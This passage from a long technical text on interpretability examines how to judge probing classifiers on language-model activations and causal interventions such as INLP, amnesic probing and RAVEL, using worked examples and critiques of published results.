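The objection applies even to a probe that acts as a lookup table. If a probe recovers the word from the activation vector and returns the word's usual part of speech, it predicts new tokens well, which it can do only if the activations identify the word. The lower bound on mutual information is as valid for this probe as for any other, even if the probe's selectivity is low.

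The usual reply is that researchers often want to know how easy a property is to extract, which is a different question. An encrypted letter contains all the information in the original for someone who has the key, but few people would say that encryption made its meaning explicit. BERT's activations cannot contain more information about a property than the sentence itself, so mutual information cannot show that BERT has done anything useful with the sentence, but a limited probe can show that BERT has made a property easier to extract.

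Both positions are coherent, and researchers can avoid much of the dispute by stating which quantity the probe estimates. Ease of extraction seems more relevant to claims about representation, because the downstream system is also limited in what it can compute. But its limits may differ from the probe's, so a property that is easy for a linear probe to extract may be hard for the downstream system to extract, or vice versa.

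### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own control, which changes the input to the probe and leaves the labels alone. A control function c discards part of the information in the activation vector. For example, c(h) might be a static vector for the word at that position, which says nothing about its context. The quantity of interest is the gain:

gain = I(Z;h) − I(Z;c(h)) = H(Z|c(h)) − H(Z|h)

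If the word alone leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech, and the full activation vector leaves 0.1 bits, the gain from context is 0.3 bits.

To estimate the gain, the researcher trains the best possible probe on each input and subtracts the loss with h from the loss with c(h). Applying a function to h cannot add information, so the true gain is never negative, but the estimate can be because each loss overstates the corresponding uncertainty by an unknown amount. Pimentel and colleagues applied the method to eleven languages and found that BERT's activations held only modestly more information about parts of speech than static word vectors.

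Low selectivity on a control task shows that a probe could have relied on word identity, but not whether the activations contain anything more about the property. A positive gain over a control function shows that they do, if the estimates are good.

Zhu and Rudzicz argued that the two methods nevertheless lead to nearly the same choice of probe. To compare them, they measured both with cross-entropy loss. Since a probe's expected loss is the remaining uncertainty plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, one can write the two criteria as

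loss on random labels − loss on real labels = constant + KL_random − KL_real

loss with c(h) − loss with h = constant + KL_c − KL_real

The constants depend on the data but not on the probe. Each divergence measures how badly the probe fits the true probabilities in one of the settings, and KL_real is the same in both lines. Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that the errors of the two methods have the same form, and in their experiments the two criteria ranked probes very similarly.

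Some of this agreement is automatic, because both criteria subtract the same loss on the real task. The remaining terms differ. KL_random is large when a probe fails to learn the random labels, and KL_c is large when it makes poor use of the control input. Rewarding a high KL_c also makes little sense when the aim is to estimate the gain, because a badly fitted control probe exaggerates the gain. Finding the best probe for each input, as Pimentel and colleagues advise, avoids this. The two criteria therefore agree on how to rank probes, but this doesn't make the two controls interchangeable as evidence about a network.

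### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as its final performance. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activation vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. Labels that follow a simple rule in the activations take few bits, because both sides can quickly learn to predict them.

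One way to calculate it is the online code:

1. Send the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Use its probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels remain.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

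L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1), summed from i = 1 to S − 1

where p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first t_i examples gives to all the labels in the next block.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two labels, and the blocks end at examples 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. With one set of activations, the successive probes have losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label on the blocks they encode, so the total is 100 + 30 + 40 + 60 = 230 bits. With another set, the losses are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 bits, and the total is 510 bits. A probe trained on all 1,000 examples might do equally well on both sets, but it needs many more examples to do so on the second.

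Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which includes the information in the probe's weights in the code length. With either code, a large probe does not score better by fitting labels that it can only memorise, because memorising them takes extra examples or extra information in its weights, which lengthens the code.

"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" repeats Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo and measures description length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the representations. A flexible probe can reach a similar accuracy on real and random labels, but with ELMo's upper layers, the random labels took several times as many bits to encode as the real ones. Description length was also much more stable than accuracy when the probe's settings or random seed changed. This is an advantage over selectivity, which depends heavily on such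 settings.

Description length also distinguishes the two kinds of random label. Labels shuffled example by example remain unpredictable however many have already been sent, so 1,000 balanced labels take about 1,000 bits or more to send. With one random label per word, each label takes fewer bits on average once words begin to recur. But description length still measures how easily a probe learns a property from labelled examples. A network's downstream system doesn't learn from those examples, and it may have learned during training to use information that is hard for a new probe to extract.

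### Other rival explanations

A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with its capacity, and other controls test some of these.

| Control | What the researcher changes | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control task | Each word type gets a fixed random label | The probe could memorise a label for each word | Whether it actually did |
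| Shuffled labels | Each example gets an unrelated label | The score comes from a leak, biased selection or luck | Memorisation and correlated properties |
| Random vectors | Noise replaces the activations | The probe has only learned how common each label is | Anything the input itself reveals |
| Untrained network | The network has random weights | The input and architecture alone make the property readable | Whether the trained network uses the property |
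| Surface-feature classifier | Simple features of the text replace the activations | Wording, length or spelling predicts the label | Any feature the researcher omits |

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used random vectors as a control in a study of relations between nouns. Their probe takes the activation vectors of two words and predicts how the words are related, for example whether one names a category that includes the other (hypernymy) or names a part of the other. It scores each relation r as e_wᵀ W_r e_v, where e_w and e_v are the two vectors and W_r is a matrix of weights. They then drew a random vector for each token, trained the same kind of probe on these vectors, and subtracted its score from the real probe's.

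Some correction is necessary because the relations are not equally common. Hypernymy accounts for about 28% of the 2.7 million pairs. If the test set had the same mix, a probe that answered "hypernymy" for every pair would get an F1 score of 0.44 on that relation, although it had learned nothing about the words. (F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.)

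Random vectors can also test memorisation, but only if a word has the same vector each time it occurs. A probe could then recognise "robin" by its vector and memorise its relations. Cao and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word its own vector and let no dictionary form appear in both the training and test sets. Their control therefore removes only what a probe can learn from label frequencies.

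They tested the role of word identity more directly by removing it. They replaced the word with a mask in models that read context on both sides, and used the preceding token's activation vector in a model that reads from left to right. They then trained new probes. The word itself tended to matter more in the left-to-right model, and its context more in the other models. Such experiments show how much the score depends on word identity, while a control task shows only how much it could depend on it.

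An untrained network is a stricter baseline than random vectors because its activations still depend on the input. It shows how well a probe can read a property before the network has learned anything. But comparing against it can understate what training achieved. In one case, probes did about equally well on an untrained layer and on ELMo's second layer, even though the ELMo layer revealed less about word identity.

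A classifier trained on surface features tests whether those features alone predict the labels as well as a probe does. Yu and colleagues trained one on character n-grams (short strings of text) from their stories. Their probes beat it at most layers in the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smallest. The probes' success in those two is therefore weaker evidence that the models had computed anything about the agent.

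Braun uses this control to detect benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training. A probe may be able to separate suspect questions from unseen ones because the model memorised the suspect ones, or because the two sets differ in topic, length or style. Braun therefore trains a second classifier on averaged word embeddings, character sequences, simple statistics such as length, and the probabilities that another model assigns to the text. The obvious measure of contamination is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy.

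In simulations, this subtraction produced many false positives when the control, a surface classifier, was hard to train. With no contamination, the false positive rate was 3% when the classifier had 96 features, 53% with 400 and 98.8% with 1,200. A classifier with more features needs more examples to find the useful ones, so its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0% as features were added, which increased the probe's advantage.

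Comparing layers avoids this problem. If a researcher gives each layer a weight w_l and the weights add up to zero, the surface classifier's accuracy cancels:

Σ w_l (probe accuracy_l − surface accuracy) = Σ w_l × probe accuracy_l

But surface differences may be easier to read at some layers than at others. To correct for this, Braun splits the unseen questions into two groups with different surface features, measures how well probes separate these groups at each layer, and subtracts the result. The correction removes this rival explanation, but it can be too noisy to show whether a model was contaminated. On real models, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution that the test used. Accounting for this extra variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and no comparison showed contamination, even for models with test questions deliberately added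 to their training data.

### Probes that no such control can tell apart

Suppose a researcher trains one probe on a alone and another on b alone in the three-coordinate network. Both probes receive the same numbers, so they have the same accuracy on the real labels and on any random ones. Their selectivity and description lengths are therefore also equal. A researcher who judges the probes by either measure will accept both or reject both, although the network uses only b.

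High selectivity does not show that the network uses a property, because a probe for z, which has no effect on the output, can be just as selective. To find out which properties the network uses, the researcher has to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

Majumdar and colleagues added the belief probes' directions to the activations of real models, then subtracted them, and compared the models' answers for one of the agents who holds a lever. The answer to whether the agent saw the event differed in 15% to 41% of scenarios, depending on the model. The answer to what the agent should do next never differed in two of the models, and differed in about 5% of scenarios in the other two. No one could have predicted from results on random labels that the same directions would affect one answer and have little or no effect on the other.

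They conclude that the models encode beliefs but do not use them to choose actions, while acknowledging that the models might use beliefs in a way that linear probes miss. The intervention was also less specific than its name suggests. The cosine between the belief and intent directions was between 0.28 and 0.57, so pushing the activations along one also moved them along the other.

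## The control condition: changing one property and leaving the others alone

An intervention can test whether a network uses a property. But one activation vector carries information about many properties, so an intervention meant to change one will often change others.

Harding's test of use therefore relies on successful proxies both for the target property, to check whether the intervention has changed it, and for other properties, to check whether the intervention has left them alone.

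### The ablate condition and the control condition

Let h be the activation vector for some input and h′ the vector after the intervention. The ablate condition for a property Z is

H(g(h′)) > H(g(h)) for every successful proxy g for Z

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities the probe gives to the labels. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.95 before the intervention and 0.7 afterwards, its entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.88 bits, so this probe passes.

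The control condition for another property Y is

KL(g(h) ‖ g(h′)) ≈ 0 for every successful proxy g for Y

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the probe's prediction has not changed. If the probability a tense probe assigns to "past" moves from 0.90 to 0.89, the divergence is about 0.001 bits. If the probability falls to 0.5 instead, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

An ablate intervention for Z meets the ablate condition for Z and the control condition for every other property. On Harding's definition, the network uses the information about Z on a given input if and only if such an intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way".

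Both conditions cover every successful proxy because nobody knows which one resembles the network's own reading. Leaving out proxies for Z risks a false negative, like the one from the probe (1, 0, 0) in the three-coordinate network, where h = (a, b, c) = (y, y, z) and the output is the sign of b.

Leaving out proxies for Y risks a false positive. In Harding's example, BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". After an intervention that prevents a probe from identifying the number of the nouns, BERT gives the two forms about equal probability. This could be because BERT uses number, but the intervention may also have scrambled the vector's information about the sentence's structure, in which case BERT may no longer be able to identify which noun is the subject.

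The requirement that the output degrade in an expected way gives some protection against this. Harding gives an example in which, after "the man with the children", a model gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If an intervention on number moves both to 50%, the output no longer favors singular or plural, as expected. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output may be worse, but it still favors the singular as strongly as before.

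Another check uses inputs where the property cannot matter. The past tense "walked" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so an intervention on number should not affect the probability a model assigns to it. If it does, Harding takes this as evidence that the intervention has disturbed some other property. The check can be run without a probe for that other property or a guess about what it is.

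The ablate condition requires only that the probe become less certain, so it also allows some changes that one would not call removal. For example, a probe that moves from 95% "singular" to 90% "plural" meets the condition. A researcher should then expect the model to favor the plural verb, not to give both forms similar probabilities.

### Deleting one probe's direction can disturb another property

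In the three-coordinate network, the probe (0, 1, 0.5) for y gives the score y + 0.5z, which always has the same sign as y, so the probe classifies every input correctly. It is not the best probe, but training on data in which y and z usually agree might produce one like it.

Suppose a researcher deletes the component of h along this probe's weight vector w, as in each round of iterative null-space projection (INLP). Since w·w is 1.25, the altered vector is

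h′ = h − [(y + 0.5z) / 1.25] w = (y, 0.2y − 0.4z, 0.8z − 0.4y)

The network outputs the sign of the second coordinate:

| y | z | b after deletion | Output | c after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 1 | −1.2 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.6 | −1 | 1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 |

The output is now −z on every input. Accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%, as it would if the network had lost y and were guessing, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. Splitting the inputs by whether y equals z reveals it, because the network is always wrong when they are equal and always right when they differ.

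Both conditions fail. The probe (1, 0, 0) predicts y with the same certainty as before. The probe (0, 0, 1) gives a different prediction for z, because its score now has magnitude 0.4 or 1.2 instead of 1.

The network in this example does use y, so the researcher's conclusion would be right, although the experiment does not properly support it. A small change to the example makes the conclusion wrong. Suppose a different downstream system ignores y, reads only c, and gives the label "z = 1" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−5c)). The probe (0, 1, 0.9) also classifies y perfectly, and deleting its direction shrinks c to about 0.06 in size whenever y and z are equal. On those inputs the network's confidence in the right answer falls from 99% to 57%, and its average loss over all inputs rises from 0.01 to 0.41 bits. The researcher would wrongly infer that the network uses y, a mistake that the control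 condition for z would reveal.

Harding makes the general point that INLP need not satisfy the control condition, but describes the circumstances too narrowly. According to the paper, deleting one probe's directions can affect a second probe when their row spaces intersect non-trivially. (A probe's row space contains all the weighted sums of the rows of its weight matrix.) In the example above, the row spaces of (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1) are two different lines that meet only at zero, and yet the deletion changes the second probe's score. For two probes with one row each, the change is

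−(w_Y·w_Z)(w_Z·h) / (w_Z·w_Z)

This is zero for every h only if w_Y and w_Z are perpendicular. An intersection is therefore sufficient for interference but not necessary, since any two directions that are not perpendicular interfere. With this correction, the same passage's remark that interference is guaranteed once there are more properties than coordinates also holds. Three lines in a plane need not share a direction, but they cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

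How much this matters depends on the directions. Two random directions in a space with 768 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so deleting one hardly affects a probe that uses the other. But the effect accumulates as more directions are deleted. Deleting r random directions removes on average r/768 of the squared length of an unrelated probe's weights, which is 39% for 300 directions, the number that Ravfogel and colleagues deleted from BERT's vectors. Directions for related properties also often overlap far more than random ones, as the belief and intent directions did in Majumdar and colleagues' experiment.

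### How to approximate the control condition

Nobody can train probes for every property, and any change to an activation vector will alter some prediction slightly. Harding therefore treats the control condition as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees, and suggests several ways of getting closer to it.

A researcher can begin with a long list of properties that might explain the network's behaviour, because extra probes require few resources. Experts on the task can propose properties, and the researcher can also prompt the model for them. Some relevant properties may not match any human concept. For these, Harding points to methods that examine the geometry of the activations or look for what the inputs that activate a neuron have in common. Harding thinks adding redundant properties does no harm. This is true if they really are redundant, but each additional independent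 direction that the researcher holds exactly fixed leaves one fewer direction in which the vector can move.

To limit changes to properties that nobody has thought of, Harding recommends the smallest change that meets the ablate condition. However, a very small change may not affect the output even if the network uses the property being ablated. Whether a change is small also depends on how one measures distance, because a short step along a direction in which activations barely vary can take the vector far outside its usual range.

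Researchers can judge whether an intervention disturbs other properties too much by comparing it with random interventions that move the vector equally far. If an intervention on number changes the output of a tense probe no more than these random ones do, there is little reason to think that it targets tense. Random interventions can also show how closely two properties are linked in the activations, if the outputs of their probes tend to change together.

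When properties are correlated, researchers need inputs without that correlation. For example, a researcher studying the number of the subject could use only sentences in which it does not predict the number of the nearest noun. The same care is necessary when training the control probes. In the three-coordinate network, setting a and b to zero removes y and leaves c unchanged. But the probe (0, 0.5, 1), which classifies z perfectly, also uses y, so the intervention changes its score from z + 0.5y to z. If the threshold for success admits this probe, the intervention fails the control condition even though it leaves c unchanged.

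Harding's most constructive suggestion is to build the condition into the intervention. Gradient-based methods change h in small steps to lower a probe's loss for some target prediction. To these one can add a penalty for every other property:

L = CE(p, g_Z(h′)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h′))

CE is the cross-entropy, p is the target prediction for Z, the sum runs over the properties to protect, and λ_Y sets how strongly to protect each one. If p gives every label the same probability, the first term pushes the probe towards complete uncertainty. The penalties have no effect on the first step, because the vector has not yet moved and each protected prediction is already at its best value. They take effect once a step changes a protected prediction.

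The penalty cannot make up for a poor choice of target probe. With (0, 1, 0.5) as the only probe for y and (0, 0, 1) as the protected probe for z, L is lowest at b = −0.5z and c = z. The protected probe's prediction is unchanged, but the network still outputs −z. The first term would have to include several probes for y as well.

All of this concerns the vector itself, but there may be many layers between it and the output. Later layers may have back-up mechanisms that hide the effect of an intervention, or they may respond strangely to a vector unlike their usual inputs. Harding suggests following the effect layer by layer, passing each later layer's activations through the model's own output layer to turn them into word probabilities. The next layer then serves as the downstream system, and the set of proxies must change to match.

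### Amnesic probing and its random baseline

Amnesic probing is the best-known attempt to test whether a model uses a property by removing that property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove one linguistic property at a time from BERT's activation vectors, passed the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Because any deletion might do damage, the paper included two controls. The first deleted the same number of random directions. The second restored the label information by appending 32 coordinates that encoded the correct label to each altered vector and retraining the output layer.

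In the first set of experiments BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Accuracy after INLP | After random deletion | After restoring the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
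| Named entities | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The result for coarse parts of speech is the most persuasive. INLP lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by only 4, and restoring the labels raised accuracy above the original 94%. That comparison is slightly unfair, because adding the labels to intact vectors also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, but the recovery was nearly complete even after allowing for this.

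The evidence for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to its parent, is much weaker. INLP deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting as many at random did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues nevertheless count dependency information among the properties that matter for predicting words. When they repeated the experiment with the word hidden, the nominal number of deleted directions was 820, more than the vector's 768 coordinates. INLP and random deletion both left nothing in the vector, and both reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. Under the paper's own rule, there is no evidence that the model uses a property if random deletion does as much harm. Deleting the whole vector also violates the control condition, because it removes every other property along with the dependency labels.

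Probes detected phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, well above the 59% from always giving the more common answer, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed predictions (a rank correlation of about 0.09), although six properties are too few to say much about the relationship in general.

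The random baseline is a good idea but falls short of Harding's control condition. It matches the number of deleted directions but not how far the vectors move. Deleting 264 random directions removes on average 34% of a vector's squared length, whereas deleting 264 directions chosen by probes might remove much more or much less, depending on how much the activations vary along them. The baseline also measures damage only to the output, not to any other property. Restoring the labels does not test the control condition either, as Elazar and colleagues partly acknowledge, because a retrained output layer that is given the right label may not need the other information that the deletion destroyed.

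### Removing what the task depends on

Nobody knows in advance whether BERT needs phrase boundaries, so there is no known answer against which to check the result of amnesic probing. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses a task for which the necessary features are known. Its models decide whether one sentence follows from another when a single phrase has changed. For example, "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" does not imply "No animals bark". The answer depends on only two features. The first is whether the new phrase is more general than the old one, more specific or unrelated. The second, called monotonicity, is whether the context allows a phrase to be replaced with a more general one or a more specific one.

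They removed these features from the vector that enters the final classifier. In the model that performed most consistently, a version of RoBERTa with 79.8% accuracy on the task, removing either feature with INLP lowered probe accuracy for that feature by 40 to 46 points but changed the model's own accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Removing both features raised the model's accuracy by 0.3 points. Even removing the correct answer to the task, treated as another property, lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

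A researcher who followed the usual reasoning would conclude that the model uses neither feature, nor anything that indicates the answer. Rozanova and colleagues consider this absurd and blame the method. INLP deletes few directions when a property has only two or three labels, which may leave redundant copies of the property in a large vector. Their figures are hard to reconcile with their claim that the final classifier is linear and so could not be exploiting information that linear probes miss. After INLP removed the correct answer, new linear probes identified it about 41% of the time, while the classifier still got 78% right on the same kind of vector. A linear classifier with that accuracy would be a successful linear probe. So either the classifier is not linear, or the probes failed to find a linear rule that exists. In both cases the intervention failed to remove information that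 the network uses, which is the false negative that the ablate condition should prevent.

The other models gave less clear results. In a second version of RoBERTa, removing the correct answer did lower accuracy by 16.5 points. In some weaker models, removing a feature raised accuracy, in one case by 13.7 points, which suggests that the deletions changed something besides the target.

Their random baselines also varied widely. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes preserved the model's full accuracy and sometimes ruined it, so comparing INLP with a single random deletion can mislead. Rozanova and colleagues propose a reversed experiment, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP would have deleted. Accuracy rose quickly, and more consistently than with random directions, as they added directions for the answer, for both features combined, or for the relation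 between the phrases. For monotonicity, the rise was not clearly faster than with random directions. These results fit expectations better, but they show that the chosen directions are enough for the classifier, not that other properties are irrelevant, because the experiment deletes nearly everything else.

### Scoring completeness and side effects together

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, come closest to testing both of Harding's conditions. They use one set of probes to design an intervention and a separate set, trained on different sentences, to evaluate it. Completeness measures how close the evaluation probe's prediction for the target property comes to the intended result. A second score measures how little the prediction for another property changes. The paper calls this score selectivity, but "preservation" is clearer because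 Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure.

For an intervention meant to remove a property with k labels, completeness is

1 − [k / (k − 1)] × TV(prediction after, uniform prediction)

TV is the total variation distance, which for two labels is simply the difference in the probability of either one. If the probe still gives "singular" 0.9 after the removal, the distance from 0.5 is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. For an intervention meant to reverse the property, completeness is 1 minus the distance from a confident prediction of the opposite label. Preservation is

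1 − TV(prediction before, prediction after) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the original prediction. The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness and preservation, so an intervention that does nothing gets a low reliability despite its perfect preservation.

The experiments used subject-verb agreement in BERT. The target was the number of the subject, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb when that noun was not the subject. Canby and colleagues trained the judging probes on sentences in which the two numbers were independent, so that a probe for one would have no reason to rely on the other. For the final layer, each method's most reliable setting gave these scores:

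| Method | What it does | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | Moves the vector to the other side of INLP's boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses a multilayer probe's prediction by gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | As FGSM, with a different search | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | As FGSM, with a different search | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
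| INLP | Deletes probe directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes directions found by an adversarial search | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both counts. The gradient methods, which rely on multilayer probes, disturbed the other noun's number most. Davies and Khakzar had warned that more expressive interventions might do this. But in layers 1 to 9 the gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep, and two of them produced the best results overall in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers. If so, the Linearity Constraint would also be less safe in those layers.

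AlterRep and INLP use the same probes, so the gap between them needs another explanation. Canby and colleagues point out that swapping "boy" for "boys" produces an ordinary sentence with the opposite number, while no English sentence has a subject with no number. A judging probe was never trained on vectors like the ones INLP produces, so there is no reason to expect it to output 50%.

INLP may still meet the ablate condition despite its low score, because the condition requires only that the judging probe become more uncertain. A completeness of 0.33 implies that the probe still gave its preferred label a probability of about 83% on average, but it was 99.4% accurate on intact vectors, so it was probably more confident before the intervention. The scores cover less than Harding's conditions because they depend on one judging probe per property and one protected property. They cannot rule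 out that another successful proxy would have given a different result, or that the interventions disturbed another property, such as tense.

More reliable interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. With most settings of AlterRep, accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 98.6% to almost zero, so BERT nearly always chose the wrong form. This is the expected result of reversing the subject's number, and it is better evidence that BERT uses that information than a fall to 50%, which many kinds of damage could cause.

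### Swapping values between inputs

Another way to avoid unnatural vectors is to take the new value of a property from a real input. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this idea, with five kinds of entity and several attributes for each. A method has to find the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that encodes, say, a city's continent. The test runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces that part with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia", but the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

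The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as it should, and the Iso score is the share in which other attributes stay the same. These correspond roughly to the two conditions, but Huang and colleagues measure them from the model's answers rather than from probes, so they do not need to decide which probes are plausible proxies. However, they can detect a disturbance only if it changes the model's answer to one of the benchmark's questions.

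The final score is the average of Cause and Iso, which penalises a low score on either one less than a harmonic mean would. A method that changes nothing has an Iso score of 1 and a Cause score of 0, so it gets 0.5. A method that replaces everything the model represents about the city would do the reverse and could also get 0.5. Readers therefore have to look at the two scores separately to tell a mediocre method from a useless one. Huang and colleagues trained the paper's most successful method on both requirements at once, which is similar to training with Harding's penalised loss.

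Harding's philosophical objection to swapping activations between inputs is that the swap assumes the second vector represents its own input correctly, and represents every other property in the same way as the first. But an account of representation should help to explain mistakes about these things. Huang and colleagues reduce the problem by generally keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly, though their test then provides little information about the model's errors.

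An experimenter can also swap only the part of a vector that a probe uses. Barez and colleagues describe a version that takes the component of one input's vector in the space spanned by the probe's weights and inserts it into another input's vector. They note that this tests whether the probe's directions are sufficient to produce the behaviour, while deletion tests the effect of losing the information. The result still depends on the choice of probe. In the three-coordinate network, swapping the component along (1, 0, 0) between inputs with different values of y changes only a, and the output stays the same. Swapping along (½, ½, 0) changes both copies, reverses the output and leaves c alone. This second probe makes a better intervention than many that classify y equally well, even though it does not use the vector as the network does.

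### Properties that cannot be separated

The control condition requires changing one property while leaving the others alone. This is impossible in principle for some pairs of properties. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so we cannot coherently change Paris's country to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe.

Harding distinguishes two situations that are easily confused. In the first, two properties are statistically independent but share an activation vector, like y and z in the example. Better interventions can deal with this. In the second, two properties are correlated in the inputs, whether or not the network encodes them in the same place. This problem may have no solution, and Harding accepts that in some such cases it is indeterminate which of the two properties the activations represent.

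If the subject of every sentence is also its first noun, the same probes succeed at predicting the grammatical number of both. The ablate condition requires an intervention to make these probes less certain, but the control condition requires it to leave their predictions nearly unchanged, so no intervention can satisfy both conditions to any useful degree.

An imperfect correlation can have the same effect if the threshold for success is lenient. If the first noun's number and the subject's number agree on 95% of inputs, a probe that detects only the first noun's number, and assigns that number a probability of 0.95, has an average loss of 0.29 bits on the subject's number. With a threshold of 0.3 bits, it counts as a successful probe for both properties. On sentences where the two numbers are independent, its loss on the subject's number is 2.2 bits, so it no longer counts as successful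 for both.

A failure to separate two properties counts as a result only once the researcher has looked for inputs on which they differ. If such inputs exist, the network's behaviour on them can often show which property it represents. If none exist, there may be nothing more to find out, and it would be more accurate to say that the network represents "Y or Z" than to name just one of them. When no method can separate two attributes, Huang and colleagues similarly regard this as information about how a model organises its knowledge. That is reasonable for one model, but the failure of every method tried so far could also mean that the methods are poor.

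### Interventions that can confirm anything

Interventions that rely on a learned map can have the same problem as probes when the map is too flexible. Many methods learn a map from activation vectors to the variables of a proposed algorithm, change a variable, and map the result back. If the network then behaves as the algorithm predicts, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions, if the map can be any function, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, so passing the test is no evidence for a particular algorithm.

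The three-coordinate network gives a simple illustration. It outputs b, which equals y. A rival theory holds that it first computes the product u = yz and then multiplies u by z, which also gives y because z² is 1. To test the theory, use the map

(a, b, c) → (a, bc, c)

The second entry is u. Dividing the second entry by the third undoes the map. If we replace u with its value u* from another input and map back, the coordinate b becomes u*z, and the network outputs u*z, as the rival theory predicts. Every such experiment will be consistent with the theory that the network computes a product, although the network only reads b.

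No linear function of the three coordinates equals u, so requiring maps to be linear would rule out the rival theory. But some networks read their activations nonlinearly, as the network that divided numbers modulo 97 did, and the same requirement would rule out true theories about them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity without the linear restriction.

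The control condition helps only if the right property is on the list of those to leave unchanged. Changing u while holding z fixed also changes y, so a researcher who had listed y would notice. But someone who believed the rival theory could reply that y should change, because it is merely the output of the multiplication.

If any map is allowed, a search for one that works can confirm any algorithm. Harding's framework is less exposed to this problem because it requires the conditions to hold for every successful proxy. A more flexible family of maps makes this requirement harder to meet, and with no restrictions, no intervention can meet the ablate condition. Both approaches therefore need a reason, beyond the interventions themselves, to think that the network uses its activations in one way and not another.

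Random labels can at least show how much freedom an intervention method has to produce the outputs it is trained for. A researcher could give each word type a fixed random label, train the method to make the model output one arbitrary word for the first label and another for the second, and test it on new sentences. If this works about as well as changing a verb by changing its subject's number, the success with number reflects the method more than the model. Elazar and colleagues argue that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do not suit amnesic probing, but amnesic probing uses INLP, which chooses its directions without using the model's output and so cannot learn to produce a particular answer, unlike a method trained on the output.
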